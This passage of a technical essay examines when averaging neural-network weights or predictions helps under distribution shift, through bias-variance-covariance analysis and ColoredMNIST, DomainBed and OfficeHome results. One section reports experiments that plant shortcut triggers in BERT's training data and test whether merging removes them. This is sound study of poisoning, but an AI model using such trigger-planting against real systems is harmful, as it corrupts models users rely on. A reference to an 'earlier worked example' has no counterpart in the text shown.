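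Ramé and colleagues first selected models using validation data from the training domains, as is standard for DomainBed, and then using validation data from the test domain. They added the second method because Ye and colleagues had warned that very high training accuracy often goes with low test accuracy when a shortcut is available. For comparison, they quote results for two invariance methods, IRM and Fishr, which are designed to steer training away from features whose link to the label differs between training domains. In the table, "Reversed" means the domain where colour usually indicates the wrong label.

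| Method | Average, training-domain selection | Reversed | Average, test-domain selection | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 51.7% | 10.3% | 55.7% | 21.5% |
| Prediction average of 20 | 51.3% | 9.9% | 51.3% | 9.9% |
| Weight average of 20 | 50.8% | 10.6% | 50.8% | 10.6% |
| Weight average of selected runs | 51.4% | 10.0% | 55.7% | 21.5% |
| IRM | 52.0% | 10.2% | 67.7% | 58.5% |
| Fishr | 52.0% | 10.1% | 68.8% | 58.9% |

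With training-domain selection, every method scored about 10% on the reversed part, the same as a classifier that uses only colour. Even the invariance methods failed, so these results don't show that averaging is worse than the alternatives.

With test-domain selection, Fishr reached 68.8%, while the uniform weight average stayed at 50.8%. A single model reached 55.7%, but its lead over the average exaggerates the harm from averaging. That model was selected for doing well on the target domain, whereas the average includes all 20 runs under either selection rule.

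The clearest sign of bias is the 9.9% score for averaged predictions on the reversed part. Averaging predictions involves no locality error, and averaging 20 runs still did no better than using colour alone. With the 90% part as the target, however, a single model scored 71.5%, averaged predictions 71.0% and averaged weights 69.1%, so averaging the weights probably added error that bias does not explain.

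### Models that rely on different misleading features

ColoredMNIST has only one misleading feature, so all runs that learn a shortcut learn the same one. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2023) argue in *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-Distribution Generalization* that when there are many such features, as in photographs, averaging can help even though the shift is in correlations. They distinguish invariant features, which predict the label in every distribution, from spurious features, which may stop predicting it when the distribution changes. An animal's shape is invariant, while its background and fur colour may be spurious. Two models that rely on different spurious features tend to make different errors, and averaging the models weakens each feature's influence.

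Their Example 1 has three classes, four invariant features and six spurious ones. Two models each use two invariant and three spurious features, and they share none. Each feature in effect casts one vote for a class. In the source, every vote is for the correct class. In the target, each spurious feature independently has a probability $p$ of voting uniformly at random among the three classes. At $p=0.9$, a spurious feature votes for the correct class with probability 0.4 and for each wrong class with probability 0.3.

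A single model always has two invariant votes for the correct class, and it can go wrong in two ways:

- All three spurious votes go to the same wrong class, which wins by 3 to 2. The probability is $2\times0.3^3=0.054$.
- Two spurious votes go to one wrong class and the third to the other. This gives a 2–2 tie, which the model gets right half the time. The probability is $6\times0.3^3=0.162$.

The error rate is $0.054+0.081=0.135$, so each model has an accuracy of 86.5%.

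Averaging the two models' predictions pools their votes, which gives the correct class four invariant votes. A wrong class wins only if it gets all six spurious votes, or if it gets five and the other wrong class gets the sixth. The probability of this is 0.010. Ties have a probability of 0.034 and occur when a wrong class gets five spurious votes and the correct class gets the sixth, or when one wrong class gets four and the other gets two. If half the ties count as errors, the accuracy is 97.3%.

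Lin and colleagues' main text gives each model's accuracy as $1-p^3/9$, or 91.9%, but that formula accounts only for ties. The proof in their appendix gives $1-5p^3/27$, which is the 86.5% above, and their simulation gave 86.6%.

Averaging the weights has the same effect as averaging the predictions in this example because the models share no features. When Lin and colleagues simulated two models that shared one invariant and one spurious feature, both kinds of averaging reached only about 94%.

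The gain from averaging depends on the spurious features failing independently. Their links to the label might instead reverse together, so that they all vote for the same wrong class. That class would then win by 3 votes to 2 in a single model and by 6 to 4 in the average, so averaging would not correct the error.

### One colour patch or thirty-two

Lin and colleagues tested the idea on MultiColorMNIST, a dataset of images that each contain a digit and 32 colour patches. In training, the colour of every patch identifies the digit. At test time, each patch independently has probability $p$ of being assigned one of ten colours at random. The researchers trained small networks from different random starting weights and averaged their predictions. At $p=0.70$, two networks scored 71.1% and 71.8% individually, and their averaged predictions scored 78.6%.

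As a control they built SingleColorMNIST, in which all 32 patches of an image have the same colour and so form a single spurious feature. They also tried larger groups of models:

| Dataset | $p$ | 1 model | 2 models | 4 models | 16 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiColorMNIST | 0.70 | 71.7% | 78.9% | 84.4% | 86.8% |
| MultiColorMNIST | 0.80 | 49.3% | 56.0% | 62.0% | 64.9% |
| MultiColorMNIST | 0.90 | 26.7% | 29.9% | 32.7% | 34.5% |
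| SingleColorMNIST | 0.70 | 37.4% | 37.3% | 37.4% | 37.4% |

A classifier that used only colour would score $0.3+0.7\times0.1=37\%$ on SingleColorMNIST at $p=0.70$. The networks scored almost exactly this, so they seem to have ignored the shape of the digit. They all made the same errors, and averaging 16 networks did not improve accuracy.

On MultiColorMNIST, a classifier that gave all 32 patches equal weight would be right nearly every time at $p=0.70$. A single network reached 71.7% accuracy, which suggests that it relied on only a few patches. Lin and colleagues checked this by blacking out patches and measuring how much the predictions changed. The two networks were sensitive to different subsets of patches, and their average was sensitive to more patches than either network alone.

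The dataset favours averaging. At $p=0.70$ each patch still indicates the correct digit 37% of the time and each wrong digit only 7% of the time, so the "spurious" features remain useful and using more of them helps. Lin and colleagues averaged only predictions here. Weight averaging needs members that start from the same pretrained model, and they had no such model for this dataset.

### The same error as bias or as variance

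Variance in the four-term decomposition includes every difference between runs. If two networks learn different patches because they started from different random weights, that difference counts as variance, however much data they have. Lin and colleagues assume unlimited training data, which removes only the variance that comes from fitting noisy labels. They nevertheless present their result as something the decomposition misses, arguing that Ramé and colleagues deal only with variance, while their own work shows that averaging makes failures due to bias less likely.

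A small example shows how the two accounts fit together. Suppose a task has two classes and two spurious features, background and fur colour. At test time, each feature points to the correct class half the time, independently of the other. Each run learns one of the features, with equal probability. It gives the correct class a score of 0.9 when that feature points to it and 0.1 otherwise. The squared error is therefore 0.01 or 0.81, with a mean of 0.41.

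On a quarter of the images both features are right, and on another quarter both are wrong, so all runs agree. On the remaining half, some runs score 0.9 and others 0.1, with a mean of 0.5. Therefore

$$\text{bias}^2=\tfrac14(0.01)+\tfrac14(0.81)+\tfrac12(0.25)=0.33,\qquad \text{var}=\tfrac12(0.16)=0.08.$$

Averaging many independent runs removes the 0.08 of variance. Suppose instead that background is the only spurious feature and every run learns it. A single run still has an error of 0.41, but all of it is bias, so averaging does not reduce it. The correlation between background and label shifts by the same amount in both cases, so the size of the shift alone does not determine how much of the error is bias. That also depends on whether different runs learn different features.

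The labels also change if we take one background model and one fur model as given, instead of as random draws. There is then no variance, and the two models simply have different biases. Each has a mean squared bias of 0.41, and their bias product is 0.25. The error of their average is

$$\tfrac14(0.41+0.41+2\times0.25)=0.33,$$

the same as the average over many runs. A zero-shot model and its fine-tuned descendant call for this kind of accounting, since they are two particular models with different training histories.

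*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) offers a third way to split the error, which does not involve training runs at all. Let $h$ be one model's prediction and $\tilde h$ the same prediction averaged over the possible values of the spurious feature, with the other features fixed. If the spurious feature carries no further information about the label at test time, then

$$\mathbb E[(h-y)^2]=\mathbb E[(\tilde h-y)^2]+\mathbb E[(h-\tilde h)^2].$$

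The last term, 0.16 in the example's $0.41=0.25+0.16$, is the error caused by relying on the spurious feature. Averaging a background model with a fur model leaves the 0.25 unchanged and halves the 0.16, again giving 0.33, because the two features vary independently. With $M$ models, the last term would fall to $0.16/M$ if each relied on a separate independent feature, but would stay at 0.16 if they all relied on the same one. The formula does not apply to the reversed part of ColoredMNIST, because colour there is highly informative about the label, but with the opposite meaning.

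Lin and colleagues' results contradict the rule of thumb that correlation shift means bias and that averaging therefore cannot help, but they are consistent with the arithmetic of the decomposition.

It is less clear how often ordinary training runs learn different shortcuts. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026), discussing earlier work on ensembles, notes that parallel runs learn noticeably different representations, but that each run still tends to learn simple features and neglect more complex ones, which is called simplicity bias. If one shortcut is much simpler than the others, most runs will probably learn it, and the resulting error will be mostly bias.

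### Averaging the weights of models with planted shortcuts

Two groups have tested weight averaging by planting shortcuts in the training data. In *Fuse to Forget*, Zaman, Choshen and Srivastava (2023) fine-tuned the language model BERT to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They added special tokens to a small part of the training data and set those examples' labels by a rule, such as which of two tokens came last. They trained six models with different rules and averaged their weights. The averaged network did little better than chance on examples whose labels followed the rules, so it barely used any of the six shortcuts. It was also more accurate on the original task than the individual models.

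Zaman and colleagues trained two models that shared one shortcut and each had another of their own. Averaging their weights mostly removed the two separate shortcuts but kept the shared one, with a small loss of accuracy.

Hess, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2025), in *Forgetting of task-specific knowledge in model merging-based continual learning*, found the same pattern in images. They took a network trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and trained two copies of it further. Half of the training images had a small patch that revealed the class, which was coloured for one copy and black-and-white noise for the other. Each copy scored above 98.5% on test images with its own type of patch, compared with about 61% for the original network on images without patches.

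Accuracy on images with either patch fell steeply as the weights moved in a straight line from the copy that had learned that patch towards the other copy. Accuracy on images without patches barely changed. When both copies had learned the coloured patch, accuracy on images with that patch stayed high along the whole line, apart from a slight dip near the middle.

These experiments support Lin and colleagues' argument for averaged weights as well as averaged predictions, but under artificial conditions. The models learned different shortcuts because Hess and colleagues trained them on different data, so the models were not identically distributed. The experiments also tested only patches that indicated the correct class, so they measured how much the averaged network relied on a patch, not how many errors a misleading patch would cause.

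Both groups started their models from a shared network that had not learned the planted shortcuts. In practice, a pretrained model may already rely on some shortcuts, and models fine-tuned from it may inherit them. Averaging those models would probably preserve the shortcuts, as it preserved the shared rule and the shared coloured patch.

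## Variance: disagreement between training runs on unfamiliar inputs

Averaging can reduce variance, the part of the error that differs from run to run. Ramé and colleagues argue that variance grows when the target contains unfamiliar inputs, and that it then dominates the error. There is good evidence that variance grows, although their own derivation is weak. The claim that variance dominates conflicts with direct measurements, in which bias accounts for most of the added error.

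### Equal on the source, different on the target

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training pipeline underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out source data. Arbitrary choices such as the random seed then determine which of these models it returns, and the models may behave very differently on other data.

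One of their examples is a standard epidemic model with a transmission rate $\beta$ and an average infectious period $D$. While nearly everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at the rate $\beta-1/D$, so early data determine only this difference. A transmission rate of 0.5 per day with a period of 5 days gives growth of 0.3 per day, and so does a rate of 0.4 with a period of 10 days. Both pairs of values fit the early data equally well, but the first predicts that 23% of the population will be infectious at the peak and the second 40%. D'Amour and colleagues show two equally good fits whose predicted peaks differ by orders of magnitude.

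They found the same problem in image classifiers. They trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet 50 times with different random seeds. They also fine-tuned a larger pretrained network, BiT, 30 times from one checkpoint, varying only the seed and the initialisation used for fine-tuning. In both groups, accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures had a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. The standard deviation rose to 2.4 points for ResNet-50 on heavily pixelated pictures and 1.9 points for BiT on pictures with strongly altered contrast. A run's accuracy on ordinary pictures poorly predicted its accuracy on corrupted ones.

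Two runs can also have the same accuracy but misclassify different pictures. On average, a pair of ResNet-50 runs predicted different classes for 16% of the pictures in ImageNet and 51% of those in ObjectNet, which shows familiar kinds of objects in varied positions and settings. For BiT, the figures were 6% and 25%.

Runs may rely on the same shortcut to different degrees. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained the language model BERT five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times to rate the similarity of two sentences. They then had each model compare a sentence about, say, a doctor with the same sentence about a man and the same sentence about a woman. For each of the 100 models, they correlated the difference between these two ratings with the real share of women in each profession. The correlations ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, even though the models did about equally well on the ordinary task.

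D'Amour and colleagues contrast underspecification with structural failures, in which a misleading feature is so predictive in the source data that the most accurate models must use it. We expect two identically trained models to share such a defect. In the decomposition, structural failures are mostly bias, while underspecification causes variance.

### Deriving Proposition 3

Ramé and colleagues' Proposition 3 links variance to the distance between source and target inputs. They treat the network as a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over functions whose values at any finite set of inputs are jointly normal. The covariance between the values at two inputs is given by a kernel $K(x,x')$, which serves as a measure of similarity. For a neural network, they use the neural tangent kernel:

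$$K(x,x')=\nabla_\theta f(x,\theta_0)^{\top}\,\nabla_\theta f(x',\theta_0),$$

where $\theta_0$ now stands for the weights at the start of training. Two inputs are similar in this sense if a small change to the weights that raises the output for one also raises it for the other. Very wide networks can fit their training data with such small changes to the weights that the gradients stay practically constant. These networks are said to be in the kernel regime.

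Before we know anything about the function, its variance at an input $x$ is $K(x,x)$. Learning its value at one training input $x_S$ reduces this by $K(x,x_S)^2/K(x_S,x_S)$. For a whole set of training inputs $X$, the standard formula is

$$\text{var}(x)=K(x,x)-K(x,X)\,K(X,X)^{-1}K(X,x),$$

where $K(X,X)$ is the matrix of similarities between training inputs and $K(x,X)$ is the row of similarities between $x$ and each of them. The labels do not appear, which is why Ramé and colleagues connect variance with diversity shift and not with correlation shift.

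The inverse matrix makes the formula hard to interpret, so they add an assumption. Every training input has the same similarity to itself, $\lambda_S$, and the similarity between two different training inputs is at most a tiny $\epsilon$. The matrix is then almost $\lambda_S$ times the identity, and

$$\text{var}(x)\approx K(x,x)-\frac1{\lambda_S}\sum_{x_S\in X}K(x,x_S)^2.$$

Suppose there is one training point, with $\lambda_S=1$ and $K(x,x)=1$. A test input with a similarity of 0.8 to the training point has a variance of $1-0.64=0.36$. At a similarity of 0.2, the variance is $1-0.04=0.96$, close to the maximum of 1.

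The last step brings in the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between two samples that compares the similarities within each sample with the similarities between them. Ramé and colleagues compute it with the squared kernel:

$$\text{MMD}^2=\mathbb E[K(x_S,x_S')^2]+\mathbb E[K(x_T,x_T')^2]-2\,\mathbb E[K(x_S,x_T)^2].$$

The first two averages are over pairs of different inputs from the same sample. The first is negligible because of the assumption about training inputs. Averaging the simplified variance over the target and using the MMD to replace $\mathbb E[K(x_S,x_T)^2]$ gives Proposition 3:

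$$\mathbb E[\text{var}(x_T)]=\frac{n_S}{2\lambda_S}\,\text{MMD}^2+\lambda_T-\frac{n_S}{2\lambda_S}\,\beta_T+O(\epsilon).$$

Here $n_S$ is the number of training inputs, $\lambda_T$ is the average of $K(x_T,x_T)$ and $\beta_T$ is the average of $K(x_T,x_T')^2$.

### Two problems with the result

For a fixed target, the formula implies that variance is higher when the training data are further from it. But we usually want to know how one model's variance changes between test sets, and then $\lambda_T$ and $\beta_T$ can change too.

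For example, with one training point and $\lambda_S=1$, two targets can have the same variance but very different MMD². Suppose each target has two inputs, and all four inputs have a similarity of 1 to themselves and 0.2 to the training point. The variance is then 0.96 on both targets. If the two inputs in the first target have a similarity of 0.4 to each other, its MMD² is $0.16-0.08=0.08$. If those in the second have a similarity of 0.9, its MMD² is $0.81-0.08=0.73$, which puts it much further from the source. The simplified formula before the rewriting is a better guide, because it depends directly on how similar the test inputs are to the training data.

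The second problem is the assumption that training inputs barely resemble each other. A new photograph from the source comes from the same distribution as the training photographs, so it should also barely resemble them. With 100 training points and a similarity of 0.001 to each, its variance would be 0.9999 out of a possible 1. Variance on new source data would already be near its maximum, so a shift could not raise it much unless $K(x,x)$ also rose.

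Ramé and colleagues sketch a more realistic version in which training inputs form groups of similar examples. They keep one example from each group and apply the proposition to this smaller set. A new source photograph can then resemble its group's representative, while a sketch may resemble none of the representatives. However, this gives only an upper bound on the variance of the network trained on all the data, so a higher bound for the target than for the source doesn't prove that the variance is also higher.

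### What is left to vary between runs

Proposition 3 keeps both the training data and the initial weights fixed and is meant to cover all other randomness in training. In the exact kernel regime, there is very little of it. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, give a formula for the prediction of such a network trained with squared error. If training continues until the network fits the data, the prediction is

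$$f(x)=f_0(x)+K(x,X)\,K(X,X)^{-1}\big(y-f_0(X)\big),$$

where $f_0$ is the network's output before training and $y$ the training labels. Everything on the right is fixed by the data and the initial weights, so every run makes the same predictions and the variance is zero. Even the order of the training batches makes no difference in the end. Each update adds some combination of the training examples' gradients, and only one combination fits all the labels.

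Runs can still differ if they stop early or use different amounts of regularisation, dropout or data augmentation, as Ramé and colleagues' runs do. But the Gaussian-process formula describes how uncertain we should be about a function after seeing its values at the training points, not how much training runs disagree.

The formula makes more sense for runs that start from different random weights. For one training point with $K(x_S,x_S)=1$ and a similarity of $s=K(x,x_S)$ to the test input, the trained network predicts $f_0(x)+s\,(y_S-f_0(x_S))$. If $C$ is the covariance of the initial outputs over random starting weights, the variance of this prediction is

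$$C(x,x)-2s\,C(x,x_S)+s^2\,C(x_S,x_S).$$

If $C$ and $K$ were the same and $K(x,x)=1$, this would be $1-s^2$, as in the example above. Lee and colleagues show that $C$ and $K$ become the same in the limit of infinite width if training changes only the last layer. If training changes every layer, they generally differ, and the trained networks do not follow the Gaussian-process formula.

Even this version does not fit Ramé and colleagues' method, because all their runs start from the same weights. Suppose instead that the runs share their initial weights but each trains on a label with independent noise of variance $\tau^2$. In the one-point example, the variance of the prediction is then $s^2\tau^2$, which is $0.64\tau^2$ when the similarity $s$ is 0.8 and $0.04\tau^2$ when it is 0.2. Variance now falls with distance from the training data, the opposite of what Proposition 3 predicts. Far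 from the data, every run keeps the starting model's prediction, so if that prediction is wrong, the error is bias.

Real fine-tuning probably does not stay in the kernel regime. Lee and colleagues found that their linear approximation closely matched several networks of practical size, but they mention an argument that networks in this regime may be too simple to represent realistic ones. Ramé and colleagues cite measurements in which the tangent kernel is nearly diagonal before training and has blocks of similar examples afterwards. In the exact kernel regime, the kernel would not change and the network's output would be linear in its weights, so the locality remainder would be zero for members with the same starting weights.

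Outside the kernel regime, each run can change the network's features differently. This could explain why BiT runs from a single checkpoint disagree much more on ObjectNet than on ImageNet, but neither version of the one-point example is enough to determine the cause.

### Bias and variance in a solvable model

Proposition 3 does not involve bias, so it cannot show that variance dominates. *The Mean is the Mirage* (2026), which merges medical-imaging models from several hospitals, nevertheless treats the dominance of variance as an established result. Averaging can help even if variance does not dominate, but if bias is large, most of the error will remain.

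Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington (2021), in *Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression*, derived exact formulas for the bias and variance of a simple network. The network has one hidden layer of fixed random weights, and training adjusts only the output layer, with a penalty on large weights. The inputs are normally distributed, with different covariances in source and target but the same labeling rule, so this is a pure diversity shift in Ramé and colleagues' sense. The variance includes the effects of randomness in the training inputs, label noise and hidden weights.

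Tripuraneni and colleagues call a shift harder if it moves more of the test inputs' variation into directions in which the training inputs vary little. They prove that, if the overall scale of the inputs stays the same, a harder shift never reduces the bias, nor the total error if label noise is low enough. It can reduce the variance, however, as it does in one of their examples.

The formulas for a very wide network show why. Let $\lambda$ be the variance of the training inputs along some direction and $r$ the corresponding quantity for the test inputs. The direction's contributions to squared bias and variance are proportional to

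$$\frac{r}{(\phi+\kappa\lambda)^2}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{r\lambda}{(\phi+\kappa\lambda)^2},$$

where $\phi$ is the number of input dimensions divided by the number of training examples, and $\kappa$ gets smaller as regularisation gets stronger. For a given $r$, the bias contribution is largest at $\lambda=0$, where the variance contribution is zero. If the training inputs do not vary at all along a direction, no run learns anything about it. The runs then agree with each other and make the same error.

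For a numerical example, suppose that $\lambda$ is 3 for half the directions and 1/3 for the other half, that $\phi=1$ and that there is no label noise. The target swaps the two values. The formulas then give:

| Effective regularisation | Squared bias, source | Squared bias, target | Variance, source | Variance, target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.057 | 0.377 | 0.064 | 0.141 |
| 0.5 | 0.188 | 0.854 | 0.085 | 0.085 |
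| 2.1 | 0.510 | 1.257 | 0.076 | 0.035 |

The same shift doubles the variance, leaves it unchanged or halves it, depending on the regularisation. The bias increases in all three cases, each time by more than the largest increase in variance.

Ordinary linear regression, by contrast, has no bias if it is unregularised, there are more examples than dimensions and the true label rule is linear. Tripuraneni and colleagues show that its error is proportional to the label noise times the average of $r/\lambda$. In the example, that average rises from 1 to 4.6, and all of the added error is variance. So whether a diversity shift mainly increases bias or variance depends on the learner as well as the shift.

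### Measurements on real images

Yang, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Bias-Variance Trade-off for Generalization of Neural Networks*, measured the bias and variance of a ResNet-34 classifier. They split the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images into two random halves and trained a network on each. Half the squared difference between the two networks' predictions is an unbiased estimate of the variance, and subtracting it from the mean squared error gives the squared bias. They repeated this for three random splits. Because the two networks were trained on separate images, the variance estimate includes the variance due to the choice of training data.

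Yang and colleagues then tested the same networks on CIFAR-10-C, a copy of the CIFAR-10 test images altered by 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise and blur. The correct labels stay the same, so this too is a diversity shift. Bias and variance both increased, but bias accounted for most of the added error. They show the amounts only in a graph and describe the increase in variance as relatively small.

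Their networks were trained from scratch, while most weight averaging uses fine-tuned models. D'Amour and colleagues' BiT runs are closer to that case, and their published figures are enough for a rough decomposition. Represent each prediction as a vector with a 1 for the predicted class and 0 for every other class. The expected squared error is then twice the error rate, and the variance is the probability that two independent runs disagree. Therefore

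$$\text{error rate}=\tfrac12\,\text{bias}^2+\tfrac12\,\text{disagreement rate}.$$

This gives the following split, in percentage points:

| Model and test set | Error rate | Due to variance | Due to bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 24.1 | 8.0 | 16.1 |
| ResNet-50, ObjectNet | 74.1 | 25.5 | 48.6 |
| BiT, ImageNet | 13.8 | 3.2 | 10.6 |
| BiT, ObjectNet | 48.0 | 12.7 | 35.3 |

Variance roughly tripled for ResNet-50 and quadrupled for BiT, so runs disagree much more on unfamiliar pictures. But bias also roughly tripled for both models, from a higher starting point. Variance accounts for about 35% of the added error for ResNet-50 and 28% for BiT. Its share of total error barely changed, from 33% to 34% for ResNet-50 and from 23% to 26% for BiT. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) calls this share "error-incoherence", although it does not estimate variance by retraining, the method used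 here.

These figures have three limitations:

- ObjectNet tests only 113 of ImageNet's classes, and these seem to be harder than average. On ImageNet pictures from those classes, the disagreement rates were already 24.5% for ResNet-50 and 9.4% for BiT, so the shift itself caused less of the increase in variance than the table suggests.
- All the runs in each group used the same training data, so any variance due to the sample counts as bias here. *Multi-Fidelity Training Reshapes Uncertainty Decomposition in Atomistic Models* (2026) notes that such comparisons can understate the variance of models of atomic energies, too.
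- Disagreement about the predicted class can increase even if the scores vary no more than before. If the top two classes have nearly equal scores, a small difference between runs is enough to change the prediction.

A recent measurement suggests that the extra variance might arise in the encoder, the part of a network that computes features. *Localising Dropout Variance in Twin Networks* (2025) used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network, to produce varying predictions from one trained model. The data came from a study of twins, with an artificial sampling bias to create a shift. On the test points classed as out-of-distribution, the variance from the encoder rose by about 0.004, while the variance from the output layers stayed flat. This fits the idea that features are less reliable on unfamiliar inputs. However, variation within one trained network differs from disagreement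 between separate training runs, so the result is only indirect evidence about the variance that weight averaging can reduce.

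## Covariance: why the averaged models must err differently

Adding members cannot reduce the expected error of their average below squared bias plus covariance. The members must make different errors to lower that limit, and whether they do depends on what they have in common.

### What the members share

Let $Z$ stand for everything that all members share, such as the pretrained checkpoint or the training sample. Suppose that all other choices are independent from one member to the next. For a given $Z$, the two members' deviations from the mean prediction $\bar f$ are then independent, and both have the mean $\mathbb E[f\mid Z]-\bar f$. The expected product of the deviations is the square of that mean, averaged over $Z$:

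$$\text{cov}=\mathbb E_Z\big[(\mathbb E[f\mid Z]-\bar f)^2\big]=\mathrm{Var}_Z\big(\mathbb E[f\mid Z]\big),\qquad \text{var}-\text{cov}=\mathbb E_Z\big[\mathrm{Var}(f\mid Z)\big].$$

So covariance is the variance due to whatever the members share, and averaging can remove only the rest of the variance. A shared training sample, as in the earlier case, adds to the covariance, and so does a common pretrained checkpoint.

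The earlier worked example had a squared bias of 0.04 and a variance of 0.12. Suppose that 0.02 of the variance comes from the checkpoint, 0.03 from the training sample and 0.07 from settings and seeds, and that these sources are independent.

| Members share | Covariance | Error, 1 member | Error, 4 members | Error, 20 members | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint and sample | 0.05 | 0.160 | 0.108 | 0.094 | 0.090 |
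| Checkpoint only | 0.02 | 0.160 | 0.085 | 0.065 | 0.060 |
| Nothing | 0.00 | 0.160 | 0.070 | 0.046 | 0.040 |

Four members trained on separate samples have a lower error than any number of members trained on the same sample. This assumes that each sample is full-sized, since splitting one dataset into four would give each member less to learn from and raise its error. Weight averaging cannot use the setup in the last row, because networks with separate pretraining usually have weights that cannot be averaged. A zero-shot model and the model fine-tuned from it also share a checkpoint, so their errors are likely to overlap too.

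If we treat $Z$ as fixed, as we did with the training sample earlier, the 0.05 in the first row counts on average as squared bias, and the floor is still 0.09. Ramé and colleagues treat the training sample as random in their four-term formula but as fixed in Proposition 3, so "variance" covers less in the proposition.

The same reasoning applies to hyperparameters. If all members use one randomly drawn learning rate, that rate is part of $Z$. Drawing a new rate for each member removes its contribution to the covariance without changing the variance of a single member. Widening the range of possible rates, however, can also make the members worse.

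### Diversity experiments on OfficeHome

Ramé and colleagues used OfficeHome to test the role of diversity. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50, pretrained on ImageNet, on three of the dataset's styles (clip art, product pictures and photos) and tested it on the fourth, art. They averaged the weights of two to nine models. Some groups came from separate runs, and others were checkpoints from a single run, saved every 50 training batches.

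Ramé and colleagues measured diversity with the ratio-error, which for two models is the number of test pictures that only one of them gets wrong, divided by the number that both get wrong. If each model misclassifies 30 out of 100 pictures and they have 20 errors in common, each also makes 10 errors of its own, and the ratio is $20/20=1$. If they have only 10 in common, it is $40/10=4$. For larger groups, they averaged the ratio over all pairs of models.

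Groups with a higher ratio-error gained more from averaging. The gain is the accuracy of the averaged network minus the mean accuracy of its members. For groups of nine, the fitted line of gain against ratio-error had a slope of 0.297. If accuracy is on a scale from 0 to 1, an increase of 0.1 in ratio-error corresponded to about 3 extra percentage points of gain. A second measure, which compares the models' internal features instead of their errors, gave a slope of 0.179.

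The slope became steeper as the groups grew. Ramé and colleagues attribute this to the factor $(M-1)/M$ on the covariance, which rises from 0.5 for two members to 0.89 for nine. If that factor were the only cause, the slope for nine members would be about 1.8 times the slope for two, and no group size could more than double the slope for two.

However, ratio-error is not the same as covariance, because it also depends on accuracy. If two models err independently at a rate $e$, their ratio-error is $2(1-e)/e$, which is 3 at an error rate of 40% and 4.7 at 30%. A high gain also does not guarantee a good average, because gain is measured relative to the individual models, which may be poor.

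Comparing ways of choosing members gives more direct evidence. Pairs of models from separate runs had higher ratio-errors than pairs of checkpoints from one run. Ramé and colleagues then ranked 60 models from 60 runs by validation accuracy, and did the same for 60 checkpoints from one good run. For each ranking, they started with the top model and added the next best to the average, one at a time, until it included all 60. Both averages started at about the same accuracy on art and improved as models were added, but the average of separate runs gradually became more accurate than the other.

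In a related comparison on the same target, a single model scored 62.9%, an average along one run 65.0%, an average of 20 runs 67.3% and an average of 60 runs 67.7%. Averaging ten runs was enough to get most of the improvement.

Ramé and colleagues also varied the training objective. Besides ordinary training, they used Mixup, which trains on blends of pictures from different styles, and CORAL, which makes the features of different styles statistically similar. An average of 60 models scored 67.7% with ordinary training, 68.4% with Mixup and 68.2% with CORAL. When the 60 models included all three kinds, the average scored 69.1%. This fits the covariance explanation, since the models no longer all share an objective. The evidence is weak, though, because the results for 60 models have no error bars and the results for 20 models overlap.

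In one comparison, averaging predictions worked better when the runs didn't share a starting point. The pretrained network needs a new last layer for OfficeHome. The averaged predictions of 20 runs scored 66.1% when all the runs started with the same random last layer, and 67.5% when each run had its own. Even 60 runs with a shared last layer scored only 66.5%. Weight averaging got worse with separate last layers, because the weights were no longer compatible.

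### Results on DomainBed

In 2022, DiWA set a record on DomainBed with an average accuracy of 68.0%, compared with 66.9% for SWAD, the previous best method. CORAL, the best method that makes features similar across domains, had scored 64.6%.

Most of DiWA's lead over SWAD came from a better starting point. For their best result, Ramé and colleagues used linear probing, which trains the new last layer alone before fine-tuning the whole network. Their results with and without it were:

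| Method | Random last layer | Linear probing |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | 64.6% | 65.6% |
| Weight average along one run | 66.6% | 67.1% |
| Prediction average of 20 runs | 67.1% | 67.2% |
| Weight average of 20 runs | 66.8% | 67.6% |
| Weight average of 60 runs | 67.1% | 68.0% |

With a random last layer, which SWAD also used, DiWA's lead over SWAD shrinks to 0.2 points, even with 60 runs. The fairest test of diversity compares averaging separate runs with averaging along a single run from the same starting point. Averaging 20 separate runs scored 0.2 points higher with a random last layer and 0.5 points higher with linear probing. With 60 runs, the gains were 0.5 and 0.9 points. Separate runs therefore help, but averaging along a single run already achieves most of the improvement over a single model. It also needs much less training, although Ramé and colleagues point out that their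 20 runs come from the hyperparameter search that DomainBed requires anyway.

These figures all come from a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, and larger networks with broader pretraining have since scored well above 68% on DomainBed. The table still shows how the methods compared on this small network, but not what the best current models can do.

### The flatness explanation

Cha and colleagues explain SWAD's success by the flatness of the loss surface, not by diversity. Their argument rests on an upper bound on the target error. In the simplified form that Ramé and colleagues give, it holds with high probability and reads

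$$\mathcal E_T(\theta)\le\tfrac12\,\mathrm{Div}(p_S,p_T)+\max_{\|\delta\|\le\gamma}\mathcal E_{\text{train}}(\theta+\delta)+\text{complexity term}.$$

$\mathrm{Div}$ measures how much the source and target inputs differ. The next term is the highest training error within a distance $\gamma$ of $\theta$. If the loss surface is flat around $\theta$, this is not much higher than the training error at $\theta$, so the bound is smaller for a flat solution.

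Ramé and colleagues object that the bound's two terms do not interact, so flatness lowers the bound by the same amount whether the shift is large or absent. The bound therefore cannot explain why averaging is especially useful under shift. They are right, but their own four-term formula has the same limitation.

Their stronger objection comes from experiments with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a training method that seeks flat solutions directly by minimising the highest loss in a small neighbourhood of the current weights. On OfficeHome, SAM's solutions were about as flat as those from averaging along a run, but less accurate on the art pictures. Combining SAM with averaging gave even flatter solutions but did not improve accuracy. Cha and colleagues had found something similar on DomainBed, where SAM raised the accuracy of single models from 63.3% to 64.5% but lowered SWAD's from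 66.9% to 65.5%.

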